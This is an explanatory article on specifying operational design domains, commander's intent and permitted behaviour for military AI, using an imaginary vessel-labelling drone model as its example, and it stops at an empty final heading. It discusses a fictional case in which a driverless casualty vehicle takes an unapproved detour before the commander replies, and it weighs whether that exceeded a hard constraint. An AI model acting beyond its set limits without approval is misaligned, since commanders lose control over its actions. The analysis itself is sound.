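# Operational design domains and commander's intent in military AI: how the permitted behaviour of a system is set

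## What do "operational design domain" and "commander's intent" mean?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions, such as terrain, weather and light, for which developers have designed and tested an AI system and in which they have grounds to expect it to work. A commander's intent is a short statement of a military operation's purpose, how in outline the force will carry it out, and what the situation should be at the end. Engineers developed the ODD for automated cars, while commander's intent grew out of the Prussian army's attempts to direct large forces over battlefields too wide for one general to oversee. Both ideas apply to military AI, where somebody has to set limits on what a system may do, based on developers' knowledge of what it does reliably, commanders' knowledge of what the operation needs, and the law.

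### The design domain

The standard definition of an ODD comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), which was first issued in 2014 and which engineers usually call J3016. It defines an ODD as the "operating conditions" under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". The conditions can concern weather, geography, time of day, or the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. One example is a commercial truck that picks up parts inside a sea port and delivers them to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Its ODD covers daytime driving within that port and on the particular roads of the route. The truck might well cope with a neighbouring road, or with the same road after dark, but both are outside its ODD because it wasn't designed for them.

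An ODD belongs to a feature rather than to a whole vehicle. A car may have one feature that drives in motorway traffic jams and another that parks it, each with its own conditions. One cannot always rank domains by size. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper*, from a body that writes standards for vehicle testing, describes a slow shuttle on fixed urban routes among pedestrians and cyclists, and a motorway system limited to four-lane divided roads in the dry. A tester can learn little about one from the other's success. The limits disappear only at level 5, the top of SAE's scale of automation. iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, the scope of a specification for writing ODDs, gives a level 5 system an unlimited domain.

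SAE International's definition covers the conditions a system is designed for, which may include conditions in which nobody has yet shown it to be safe. Guidance from the University of York largely addresses this problem by calling for evidence that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. If developers cannot provide enough evidence, they may have to restrict the conditions further. A runtime monitor is software that checks during use whether the system is still within its limits, and a fallback is what the system does when it detects that it is outside them. In one of SAE's examples, a vehicle with a serious fault switches on its hazard lights, pulls onto the road shoulder, parks and summons help.

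One of SAE's own examples is a vehicle that drives only within a defined military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. These limits cover only place, light and speed, and nobody on the base is trying to push the vehicle out of its domain. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that ODDs had not spread beyond such automotive attributes, and proposes a version for AI systems in general. For military command and control, meaning the direction of forces and the staff and networks that support it, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests that testers first specify a "bounded mission and behavioral envelope". They would tie their confidence to a particular role, such as advising or planning, and draw test scenarios from the declared space. The same paper acknowledges that the analogy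 with cars is weaker here, because engineers can largely list weather, road classes and speeds in advance, but the conditions in a contested space are harder to list. An opponent who learns which conditions the list omits also has good reason to create them.

### Intent and mission command

The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) defines the commander's intent as "a clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose, method and end state". The purpose is the reason for acting, the method is a broad outline of how the force will act, and the end state is the condition that should hold when the operation is over. Where necessary, the statement also includes the available resources and constraints. It is meant to let people keep working towards the result without new orders when events depart from the plan.

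Commander's intent is central to mission command, in which superiors state the result they want and subordinates choose how to achieve it. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces the approach to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena in 1806 (the manual misdates the battle to 1809). The reformers saw that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of that staff in 1857, held that no plan of operations could be relied on with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so he wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders and leave tactical details to subordinates. The German army wrote his ideas into its regulations in 1888, and officers came to call the approach *Auftragstaktik*, or mission tactics.

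Grant's letter to Sherman of April 1864, which the U.S. Army reprints as a model, shows how commander's intent can be put in writing. Grant, commanding the Union armies in the American Civil War, explained that he meant to work all parts of the army together. Sherman was to break up Johnston's army and get as far as he could into the enemy's interior, damaging the enemy's war resources on the way. "I do not propose to lay down for you a plan of campaign," Grant added. He gave Sherman the task and explained how it served the larger plan, but left him to decide how to carry it out.

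Current definitions of mission command differ in emphasis. The U.S. Army's definition focuses on who decides. Under it, mission command "empowers subordinate decision making" and decentralises execution as far as suits the situation. NATO's definition, which *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes, advocates "centralised, clear intent with decentralised execution" and a style that describes the "what" without necessarily prescribing the "how". The paper considers this wording too weak. It argues that mission command is an empty idea if a superior delegates only execution, because even Russian command, which it treats as the opposite model, leaves execution to subordinates. In its view, a superior should centralise the intent and as little else as possible.

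Australian doctrine is less purist. It places mission command at one end of a spectrum and prescriptive command, with detailed orders and strict compliance, at the other, and observes that no commander relies wholly on either. Its example is Lieutenant General John Monash's attack on Hamel in mid-1918. During planning, Monash gave up his preference for leading with tanks and accepted his subordinates' plan for an infantry attack behind a rolling barrage. Once the fighting began, he insisted on one plan and one set of orders, because tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft had to coordinate their timing. The force took its objectives within 93 minutes. The doctrine leans towards mission command but recommends tighter control where a miscalculation could be disastrous, and usually for offensive cyber operations. A commander who gives a machine narrow, detailed instructions may therefore still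 be following military tradition, since commanders sometimes instruct people in the same way.

The Australian Defence Force says that even mission command, at the freer end, "is not unrestricted freedom". Subordinates must give a backbrief, explaining their understanding of the task to the commander so that both can check it. Without one, according to the doctrine, the commander will imagine one battle while the subordinate fights another.

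### Orders and rules of engagement

An order assigns a task, and the commander's intent gives the reason for it. Mission orders, which are used in mission command, state the result and leave the method open. *Five Elements of Campaigning*, published by Grounded Curiosity, an Australian site for military professionals, says they should give enough direction without being so detailed that they stifle initiative.

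The difference matters most when circumstances change. Suppose a company has orders to seize a bridge by noon so that a relief column can cross the river, and the enemy destroys the bridge at ten. The company can no longer carry out the order, but the intent still applies, and a company commander who knows it will look for a ford. The U.S. Army expects subordinates to do this when existing orders no longer make sense. It describes *Auftragstaktik* as going further, requiring leaders to adapt to the situation as they saw it, even where that meant departing from earlier directives.

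Rules of engagement state when, where and against whom a unit may use force, and unlike some other orders, they cannot be set aside to fulfil the commander's intent. The company commander may not shell a farmhouse that the rules protect, even if the column needs a crossing. The U.S. Army separately requires commanders at all levels to ensure that their soldiers follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Anyone who gives orders to a machine therefore has to mark which ones it may reinterpret in light of their purpose.

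### Systems that advise and systems that act

A decision-support system gives information or recommendations to people who then decide. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes one kind, which generates courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes another, which merges sensor data into a common picture of the situation without recommending anything.

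The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Hepworth and colleagues call this the most commonly cited definition but add that none is universally accepted. Many military machines fall outside this definition, such as a driverless supply truck, which acts by itself but is not a weapon. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) recommend applying the word "autonomous" to functions instead of whole systems. A drone, for example, may fly itself home but still wait for a person to choose every target. SAE International similarly assigns an operational design domain (ODD) to a feature.

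For a decision-support system, permitted behaviour concerns outputs: which questions it may answer, from which data, for whose use, and how confident it must be before it flags something. A planning tool might be allowed to rank supply routes but not to propose targets. Whoever acts on its advice is still bound by law and orders, which provides a second safeguard, but it can be weak. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues that automation bias, the tendency of operators under pressure to follow a machine's recommendation without examining it, blurs the line between supporting a decision and automating one. For an autonomous weapon, permitted behaviour covers movement, tracking and the use of force. The system's output can take effect without any further human decision, so the limits must be set before activation unless a supervisor can still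 communicate with the weapon.

### Permitted behaviour as an overlap

A system's permitted behaviour is whatever three sets of limits all allow. The ODD sets out the conditions in which developers have shown that the system works. Law and rules of engagement limit what it may do in those conditions. Mission parameters, such as an area, a time limit or a confidence threshold, restrict it further to what the commander wants on a particular mission.

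An ODD lists conditions, whereas the other limits mostly concern actions, so it helps to think of each set as containing pairs of a situation and an action. Let D be the pairs in which the situation lies inside the ODD and the action is one the developers tested there. Let L be the pairs that law and rules of engagement allow, and M the pairs that meet the mission parameters. Permitted behaviour is then the intersection:

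P = D ∩ L ∩ M

Suppose an armed drone's developers tested it against tanks in open desert by day. At noon, in clear desert air, it detects an enemy tank with no civilians nearby. The situation is inside the drone's operational design domain, and the law and the rules of engagement allow an attack. But the commander has confined the mission to the east bank of a river and the tank is on the west bank, so the drone is not permitted to fire.

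Because P is an intersection, each set can only remove actions from it. A commander who adds the west bank to the mission does not make the drone reliable in a sandstorm, and a flawless test record does not authorise it to fire. In a sandstorm, none of the drone's ordinary actions remains in P, but an aircraft in flight has to do something. Its developers therefore have to design and test a fallback for conditions outside the domain, and that fallback also has to be lawful.

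Different people set these limits, at different speeds. In Annett and Giordano's scheme, system architects encode the basic logic, operational commanders define mission parameters and ethical boundaries, and field supervisors keep the power to override. This gives commanders more authority than they have, since much of L comes from treaties and governments. For instance, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to carry out a weapons review, which is a legal check of any new weapon or method of warfare. A commander can redraw an area on a map in a minute but cannot redo the review or the testing.

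Many actions usually remain inside the overlap, and something has to select among them. In planning software, a hard constraint is a condition that the plan must meet regardless of any benefit from breaking it, while an objective is a quantity that the system tries to raise or lower and can trade against others. A reporting condition is a stated event that requires the system to inform a human or ask for a decision. Intent guides the person who chooses the parameters and, so far as a machine can represent any of it, the choice among the remaining actions, but it has no set of its own in the formula.

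Hepworth and colleagues illustrate these pieces with a fictional case, in which the vehicle's abilities are also invented. A commander sends a driverless ground vehicle to carry an unconscious soldier to surgery. Developers trained, evaluated and certified the vehicle for such missions months earlier. The end state is the soldier's arrival in surgical care. The commander picks one of three routes and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, which ranks two objectives. The vehicle must report at once if its exposure to detection rises above nominal limits. It must also notify the commander, with a recommendation, if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the expected travel time. Dust on the track later slows the vehicle, adding 2–3% to the travel time, and it carries on. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message that fails to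 get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour partway through.

Hepworth and colleagues count this as mission command succeeding with a machine, because the vehicle relaxed a directed constraint to serve the commander's intent. But the order doesn't settle whether the detour was permitted, because the commander told the vehicle to notify him without saying whether it should wait for his answer. If the 5% figure was only a reporting condition, the vehicle only had to notify the commander, which it tried to do, so it stayed within its permitted behaviour. If the figure was a hard constraint until the commander lifted it, the vehicle was outside its permitted behaviour from the moment it turned off until the approval arrived.

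## How is the operational design domain of a military AI tool specified?

Developers have to settle an ODD before they collect training data, and long before a commander marks out a mission area. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes how EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, requires developers to define an ODD for the machine-learning part of a system. That ODD then guides how they select, collect and prepare the data, so a mistake in it can carry over into the model. For example, if the specification leaves out dusk, the model will have no pictures of ships at dusk to learn from.

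One example is an imaginary model that labels vessels in images from a maritime patrol drone. Its figures are also invented, but its developers would face the same choices as developers of real models.

### From a task to a set of ranges

The specification starts with the task and the people who will use the result. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that people should name the particular system they mean, because a criticism of one military system often doesn't apply to another. They add that people can rarely judge from the system alone whether its use is permissible, since context and limits of use usually matter more. The UK Ministry of Defence gives project teams five starting questions, reproduced in the training card *The UK's AI Principles*. Teams write down which human decisions the tool will replace, support or inform. They also describe the conditions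 it will work in, including the physical environment, the mission types, the users and the time pressure on them.

For the vessel model, the developers might write, "label each vessel at least 8 metres long in a still image with one of six classes, for a qualified analyst ashore who decides whether to send an aircraft for a closer look." Under this description, the model does not judge whether a vessel is hostile or pass targets to a weapon. An analyst with ten minutes can compare a label with other reports, so the developers can tolerate some errors. Those errors would be unacceptable if the user were a gunner with ten seconds, so the same software would need a different ODD for that use.

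The developers then list the attributes that affect performance, which differ sharply between settings. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2025) contrasts underwater vehicles, which work among shifting currents, salinity and noise from marine life, with satellites, which follow predictable orbits. The attributes also depend on the sensor, since salinity affects sonar but hardly affects a drone's camera. Testers can find the attributes with the classification tree method, common in the car industry, which splits the possible inputs into aspects and each aspect into classes. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) considers trees too simple for a full ODD and calls for more general structures. Engineers also need help from people who know the setting, because an engineer who knows how a lens renders a small hull may never have seen a fishing fleet leave harbour.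 According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the UK Defence AI Centre's handbook for practitioners sorts project roles into business, technical and user groups and stresses that all three should be represented.

Each attribute then needs a permitted range. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, gives a simple example from a factory, where a model checks images of welds for defects. Experts on the process set limits for image brightness and allowed the image to rotate by up to 30 degrees either way and the piece to shift by up to 5 millimetres. A factory can keep within such limits because it can hold its camera and parts almost still, which nobody can do for a drone over the sea.

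It is easy to put a range on the wrong quantity. Altitude seems an obvious attribute for a drone, but what affects the model is how many pixels a vessel fills. For a vessel seen side-on, the width of sea that one pixel covers is roughly

pixel width = distance to vessel × size of sensor element ÷ focal length

The specification has to limit the distance from camera to vessel as well as the drone's altitude. With sensor elements of 5 micrometres and a 100-millimetre lens, one pixel covers 0.2 metres at a distance of 4,000 metres, so an 8-metre boat spans 40 pixels. At 6,000 metres it spans about 27. Suppose tests show that the model needs 40. A drone flying at a permitted 1,500 metres can still point its camera towards the horizon and photograph a boat 6,000 metres away, which would span too few pixels for the model.

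A specification may also permit combinations of conditions that nobody has tested. If it has five attributes, each divided into four bands, it contains 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Testers could cover every band of every attribute in as few as four flights, which would leave 1,020 combinations untested. Many of these will be harmless, and developers can use results from similar combinations to argue that they are. Others will cause more trouble than either condition alone. The model may handle small boats and rough water separately but lose small boats in rough water, because breaking waves look like white hulls. The developers should explicitly exclude that combination, since the separate ranges would permit it.

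The model also depends on conditions that are not given as ranges. The developers of the vessel model assume that crews clean the lens, that the radio link doesn't compress images more heavily than in the tests, and that shipping in the patrol area resembles shipping in the training set. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive better known as JSP 936, requires models for real-world use to come with such information, including assumptions, dependencies, known errors and weaknesses. Anyone who wants to reuse a model must also have access to this information. Otherwise, a second unit could use the vessel model in another sea and not know which assumption no longer held.

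The last step is to link every range to evidence. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which concerns US defence, does this through "assurance claims", each supported by evidence that can range from the origin of the training data to reports of cybersecurity tests. One claim for the vessel model might be that it labels at least 90% of fishing vessels correctly at the roughest permitted sea state. Ninety correct answers out of 100 would not establish this, because the true rate could plausibly be between about 83% and 94%. If all 100 images came from one afternoon, they would support the claim even less, because they resemble each other. Where the evidence is insufficient, the developers have to narrow the range or collect more evidence.

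The UK Ministry of Defence uses the term "approved ODD" for the environment in which the AI has demonstrated acceptable performance. The approved ODD can be much smaller than the ODD the developers designed for, and it is the one a commander should see.

### What a military version adds

Civilian engineers can start from a ready-made list of attributes. For automated driving, the British Standards Institution's PAS 1883 (2020) and the international standard ISO 34503 (2023) sort these attributes into three branches. Scenery covers fixed features such as road types, junctions and bridges. Environmental conditions include weather, light, airborne particles such as smoke, and connectivity. Dynamic elements are other traffic and the vehicle itself. Each branch divides further, so that weather, for example, includes rainfall, for which an engineer can set a limit in millimetres per hour.

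Much of this also applies to the vessel model. Coastlines, harbours and oil platforms are scenery, while sea state, haze and the height of the sun are environmental conditions. But an enemy, unlike the weather, will change tactics until it finds one that works. When the British armed forces buy a civilian robotic system that contains AI, the UK Ministry of Defence requires them to identify the "military delta" in its ODD, which is the difference between the possibly benign conditions it was designed for and those of military use. They must then test how much performance drops, focusing particularly on what an adversary might do.

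An adaptive enemy is hard to specify because there is no scale on which to set a limit. West, Keene and colleagues argue in *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability* that the side that adapts faster has the advantage in war. Developers can at least list the enemy tactics they have tested the system against, such as repainted hulls, tarpaulins over deck guns and inflatable decoys. They should also set a date when the list must be reviewed.

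Jamming and deception need separate entries in the specification. Jamming drowns out a signal, so a receiver can often detect it, and the specification can set a maximum position error or a minimum signal strength. Deception supplies a false signal that may fall within every specified limit. For example, a ship can broadcast another ship's identity, and the receiver will record a clear message. The UK Ministry of Defence requires security analyses to consider such misleading inputs and the poisoning of training data, in which an adversary plants false examples before the system is in use.

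Civilian taxonomies cover connectivity, but a military developer should expect the tool to lose it. Daniels, in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises US forces to presume that most future operations will take place where connectivity is poor or nonexistent. An ODD that requires a constant link would exclude most of the situations for which the forces bought the tool. A better ODD states how long the tool can work without a link and which functions continue. The vessel model could run on board and store its labels, but its analyst would not see them until the link returned, when a label might be too old to act on.

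The presence of civilians and friendly forces affects how well a system performs, as well as whether an attack is lawful. Training data from peacetime shipping may show ferries only with their lights on and fishing boats only in their usual grounds, but both may behave differently in wartime. Allied vessels may be missing from the data because nobody expected the model to have to recognise them. Friendly jamming can also break friendly communication links. The ODD should state how crowded a scene the model can handle and which types of allied vessel it can recognise.

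The specification should also cover operator training, because tests measure how a tool and its operators perform together. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology recommends thorough training for operators of decision-support systems in what the systems can and can't do, with examinations and official qualifications for those involved in lethal operations. If all the analysts in the trials had such a qualification, a commander can learn little from the results about how an untrained replacement would interpret the same labels.

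### The vessel model in full

The table sets out an ODD for the imaginary vessel model. Conditions listed under "excluded" are outside the ODD even when each individual value is within its range.

| Attribute | Permitted | Excluded | Who or what checks it | Evidence the developers need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and user | Class labels on still images, for an analyst who qualified within the past year | Automatic cueing of a weapon | Mission software; training records | Trials with qualified analysts |
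| Sensor | Daylight camera of the tested type, with a 100 mm lens | Digital zoom; compression above the tested level | Camera status data | Labelled images from the same camera |
| Altitude and distance | 300–1,500 m up; vessel within 4,000 m | None | Altimeter and camera angle | Results for each band of distance |
| Sea state | 0–4, meaning waves up to 2.5 m | Sea state 4 with a vessel under 15 m | Forecast less than six hours old, or a ship's report | Flights in each sea state, with small boats present |
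| Light | Sun at least 10° above the horizon | Camera pointing into the sun's reflection | Clock, position and camera angle | Images from morning to evening in several seasons |
| Vessel classes | Tanker, cargo ship, ferry, fishing vessel, patrol boat, warship | Known decoys and disguised vessels | Regional shipping survey; the analyst | Results for each class, including repainted hulls |
| Age of training data | Newest images no more than 12 months old | Any period after a report of a new vessel type, until retesting | Date in the model's records; intelligence officer | Accuracy of older versions on newer images |

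The row on vessel classes is hard to apply. The model is reliable only for the six classes it has learned, but the crew cannot check a vessel's class before running the model, because the class is what they want to know. If the model meets a research ship, it may label it a cargo ship with high confidence. The survey in the table partly addresses this by showing which types normally sail in the area. If a seventh type is common there, the commander should treat the area as outside the domain, or the developers should give the model a way to answer "unknown" and test how often it does so correctly. Even a correct label describes only the vessel's type, so a vessel labelled as a fishing boat may still be laying mines.

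The age limit in the last row is a rough proxy for whether the sea still looks as it did in the training images. Engineers call a significant change of this kind data drift. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* points out that a drifting model ends up working in a domain where nobody has properly evaluated it. CSIS, a Washington research institute, warns in *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use as data, adversaries and circumstances change. Twelve months may therefore be too long in a war and shorter than necessary in a quiet sea. For this reason, the table also specifies that a report of a new vessel type closes the domain, whatever the date.

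### Writing the domain as a logical condition

A specification in prose leaves room for argument. The same table becomes a single expression if each entry is a condition that is either true or false:

inside = user and sensor and altitude and distance and sea and light and class and age and not (rough and small) and not (glare)

Here "sea" stands for "the sea state is between 0 and 4", and "rough and small" stands for "the sea state is 4 and the vessel is under 15 metres long". The other exclusions in the table would be written the same way. Because "and" joins the conditions in the expression, a single false condition puts the drone outside its domain.

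The word "or" comes in when a tool has more than one way of working. Suppose the developers add a thermal camera for use at night. They shouldn't simply widen the light condition to "day or night", since the thermal camera may need calmer water or a shorter distance. The safe form joins two complete sets of conditions:

inside = (daylight camera and its conditions) or (thermal camera and its conditions)

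Otherwise the expression would permit mixtures, such as the daylight camera at midnight.

A sensor, a database or a person must check each condition, and any of these can be wrong. If the altimeter can be wrong by 20 metres, the software should accept only readings from 320 to 1,480 metres, so that the true altitude stays between 300 and 1,500. A person's judgement should be recorded with a name and a time, because an analyst's report of a calm sea at dawn may no longer hold at noon. Developers also have to ask whether an enemy could falsify the check. The sun's calculated height is fairly safe, because faking the satellite position by 100 kilometres changes the angle by less than one degree, but a ship's broadcast identity is far easier to fake.

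Sometimes a check gives no answer because, for example, the forecast is nine hours old or the camera-angle sensor has failed. The condition is then unknown, and the specification should treat it as outside the domain. Conditions that use the word "not" make this easy to get wrong. If a program records a missing glare reading as "no glare", then "not glare" comes out true, and a drone with a broken sensor passes a check that a working drone might fail. A cautious default also places anything the specification doesn't mention outside the domain, although software can apply this only to things it can detect.

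Some conditions cannot be measured directly. For example, no instrument on a drone can confirm that the enemy is not disguising its vessels, although disguise would affect the model's performance. The developers should first look for a measurable substitute, such as the rate at which analysts overrule the model's labels, and leave a margin because the substitute is imperfect. If they find none, a named intelligence officer can judge whether the condition holds and set a time when that judgement expires. The developers can also try to make the condition unnecessary by training and testing the model on disguised vessels until disguise makes little difference to its performance.

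When none of this works, the condition should move from the logical expression to the list of assumptions, with a note of what would show it to be false. A condition that nobody can check is falsely reassuring if it stays in the expression, because somebody will eventually program it as permanently true. The commander then has to decide how much to rely on the tool while the assumption is in doubt. With the vessel model, the commander might use labels only to choose where to look next. If a wrong assumption could kill people and nobody can test it, the developers should exclude that use.

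### Decision-support systems

For digital systems such as planning tools, the UK Ministry of Defence recommends an ODD that covers the context of use and the other digital systems the AI has to work with. Developers may assume that a planning tool needs no ODD because altitude and weather don't affect it, and auditors have often worked on that assumption. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* observes that most assessments of algorithms examine a system's general properties without considering the conditions of use. In aviation, by contrast, regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements. The Ministry also warns that errors in digital systems may be harder to see because the output is usually not physical. For example, a wrong paragraph from a language model can read as well as a correct one.

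The limits of such a tool cover its data sources, what people ask it to do, who its users are and how much time they have. Wood and colleagues describe Palantir's MetaConstellation, a commercial platform that combines satellite images, radar, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social media posts. An ODD for a tool like this would name the permitted sources, the maximum age of data from each, and the combinations too weak to rely on, such as unconfirmed social media posts. If one of the sources is the vessel model, that model's ODD also applies to the planning tool. A label made at sea state 6 is unfit for the map even if the planning software is working perfectly, so each label should include a record of whether the drone was inside its domain.

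In the worst scenario of the British training case *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a commander under time pressure launches a strike recommended by an AI system with flawed data on civilian movements. The strike kills too many civilians and misses its objective. Among other remedies, the case suggests that the system highlight the limits of its civilian data or require further validation before recommending an airstrike. An ODD could go further and allow the tool to recommend strikes only when its civilian data are recent and sufficiently complete. The tool would still plan supply routes when those data were missing.

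The task matters because the same software can do one task well and another poorly. CSET distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws from those that involve human interactions, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. A tool might estimate a convoy's fuel consumption well but have little basis for predicting whether the enemy will defend a town. It can present both answers with the same confidence. CSET also warns that flexible systems without well-defined uses confuse operators and invite misuse. This problem is particularly acute with language models, which will answer almost any question, so the ODD should list the permitted tasks and treat all others as outside it.

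The level of command is easy to overlook. The European Defence Agency's *AI Use Cases for Defence* lists the users and level of command for each case. It places human control of an armed drone at the tactical level, where units fight individual engagements, and autonomous cyber defence at the operational level, where commanders coordinate a campaign. A tool trained on brigade exercises, with a few thousand soldiers and plans for the next two days, may give poor advice to a corps headquarters planning for a month. The mismatch may not show in the incoming data, because the corps uses the same maps and many of the same reports.

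The time available for a decision can be too short or too long for a tool to be suitable. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that people find it difficult to verify these systems' recommendations independently under time pressure. Suppose a tool offers three plans and a staff officer needs 15 minutes to check each, while the reports behind them are out of date after two hours. The tool is then suitable for decisions that allow between 45 minutes and two hours. If the commander has 20 minutes, the tool could offer one plan instead of three, provided the developers have tested it that way, but the staff would then be unable to compare plans.

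Checking almost all of these limits requires people or records. Software can read the date on a satellite image, but it may not be able to detect that a colonel is using a tool meant for captains or that the general wants an answer quickly. The ODD of a decision-support system therefore depends more on discipline in the headquarters than the drone's does.

### What official guidance requires

Official guidance covers many of these points but uses varying terms for them. The UK Ministry of Defence uses the term "ODD" throughout JSP 936. Developers should show that their data are relevant to the intended behaviour in the ODD, and verification data should include cases inside, on and beyond its boundary. Teams must define the approved ODD clearly, demonstrate safe behaviour outside it and monitor whether the system remains within it. The directive marks compulsory requirements with "must" and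 good practice with "should", and the ODD of a digital system falls under "should". Its cover note describes the document as in many ways an ideal end state, because many of the supporting tools are still in development. A British team may therefore be required to define an approved ODD before there is a settled method for doing so.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), issued in February, emphasises testable requirements and a "concept of employment", which describes how the force will use the system. It calls for involving testers early, so that their measurements can shape both the system and the plan for its use. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), issued in September, reports that requirements and concepts of operation are often too broad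 or too narrow, inconsistent, subjective or untestable. It excludes human decision aids that do not physically act, so a team testing a planning tool has to use the February guidebook instead.

These terms overlap with "ODD" but don't replace it. "Identify 90% of fishing vessels" is a requirement, and "patrol the strait each morning" belongs in a concept of employment. The crew can't learn from either one whether the model works in haze. A team that follows the American wording can still specify a full ODD if it attaches conditions to each requirement. Without those conditions, the tester cannot know which flights to plan, and the developer can meet the 90% figure by testing only in clear weather.

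The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) uses the term "ODD" and includes a diagram comparing civilian with military ODDs when discussing how AI changes assurance. It also recommends a managed shift towards more assurance during use, which suits settings where developers cannot foresee everything. NATO's vocabulary is looser. The alliance's Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC) addresses its AI handbook to all NATO commands and emphasises meaningful operational metrics, domain expertise and monitoring over time. These would help a team write an ODD, but they don't provide a format for one. In 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence reported that NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI.

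In its guidance for commanders, CSET asks whether people have defined and understood the "scope" of a decision-support system, and whether the operating environment differs meaningfully from the training data. It recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use the system, and that forces prepare to adapt the settings as conditions and risk tolerance change. This advice merges mission parameters with the ODD. A commander who reads it as permission to change the tool's scope may approve a use for which the developers have no evidence.

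### Can anyone describe a war in advance?

Soldiers have good reason to doubt the value of specifying an ODD. Moltke's doubts about plans also apply to an ODD, which is a kind of plan written even earlier and by people further from the fighting. According to CSET, nobody can fully remove the uncertainty about questions such as what the enemy will do. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* acknowledges that nobody can list every situation even on roads. The objection is that if developers can't foresee the war, the conditions in their table won't match it.

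An ODD only has to define the conditions in which the developers have evidence that the tool works, so it does not have to predict the course of a war. The table for the vessel model lists daylight, moderate seas and close range as the conditions in which the labels are useful, and a crew can check those on the day. The developers do not need to describe every condition outside the domain, or predict where the enemy fleet will go and what it will attempt. The drawback is that the tool may be outside its domain on the night when the commander most wants it, but a commander who knows this beforehand can assign a crewed aircraft.

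The reply works only for attributes that somebody thought to list. Imagine that in the first week of a war, merchant captains paint large white crosses on their decks to show their neutrality, and the model starts labelling cargo ships as ferries. The sun is high, the sea is calm and the data are four months old, so every condition in the table is met. Deck paint wasn't in the specification because it didn't matter in peacetime. An analyst may notice the odd labels and report them, and the developers can then add a row to the table and retest. Until then, the drone will keep mislabelling ships while operating within its approved domain.

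## How is the domain tested, and what happens when the system leaves it?

After developers have specified an ODD, testers have to find out how well the system works throughout it, but they can try only a small part. Suppose the specification has eight attributes, such as distance, sea state and light, each divided into four bands. That makes 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations, and trying each one once would take about 18 years at ten test flights a day. Real domains are larger. Twenty attributes with four bands each would give about a trillion combinations, and the US Department of Defense estimates in its September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems that the conditions and scenarios such a system may meet could easily number in the billions or trillions.

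### Covering the domain

Problems often arise when just two conditions coincide, so testers can aim to cover every pair of values. Eight attributes form 28 pairs, and with four values per attribute, each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, for a total of 448. Each flight has one value for every attribute, so it covers 28 of these combinations. Covering all 448 therefore takes at least 16 flights, and ordinary software can find a set of about 30 that does it. The number of flights grows slowly as attributes are added. Twenty attributes have 3,040 combinations, which a few dozen flights can still cover.

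This method, called pairwise testing, would expose the vessel model's failures on small boats in rough water. But testers could easily miss the problem if the model lost those boats only at long range. Eight attributes have 3,584 combinations of three values, and 30 flights cover at most 1,680 of them. Covering all 3,584 would take at least 64 flights, and in practice often more than a hundred.

Pairwise testing also gives little idea of how often a system fails. Each pair appears in about two of the 30 flights, so if the model fails one time in ten when that pair occurs, the testers have about an 80% chance of seeing no failure. Each combination of values describes a single moment, so the test plan also misses problems caused by a sequence of events, such as when a drone loses its radio link, regains it and receives an hour of outdated orders all at once.

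Simulation can fill some of these gaps, since a computer can run thousands of virtual flights overnight. The US Department of Defense treats it as a complement to live testing, and advises testers to check that simulated results match real ones in both average and spread. A simulator with the right average but too little variation will miss the system's worst performances. The Washington think tank CNAS, in *Safe and Effective* (2025), recommends that the department give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, which could include shared models of adversaries, so that programmes don't each build their own. This would save effort, but a flaw in a shared tool would distort the results of every programme that used it.

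Boundary testing is designed to find where performance starts to fall. Software runs many simulated trials, concentrating on conditions where the results vary widely or change abruptly, and testers then test the real system under those conditions. If the vessel model labels boats well at 2,000 metres and badly at 6,000, the software can locate the drop to within about 60 metres by halving the interval six times. Each step would take many images, because results also vary by chance. The method depends on a representative simulation. If the simulated waves are too smooth, the software will place the boundary too far out, and the developers will approve distances at which the real model fails.

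### What a clean record is worth

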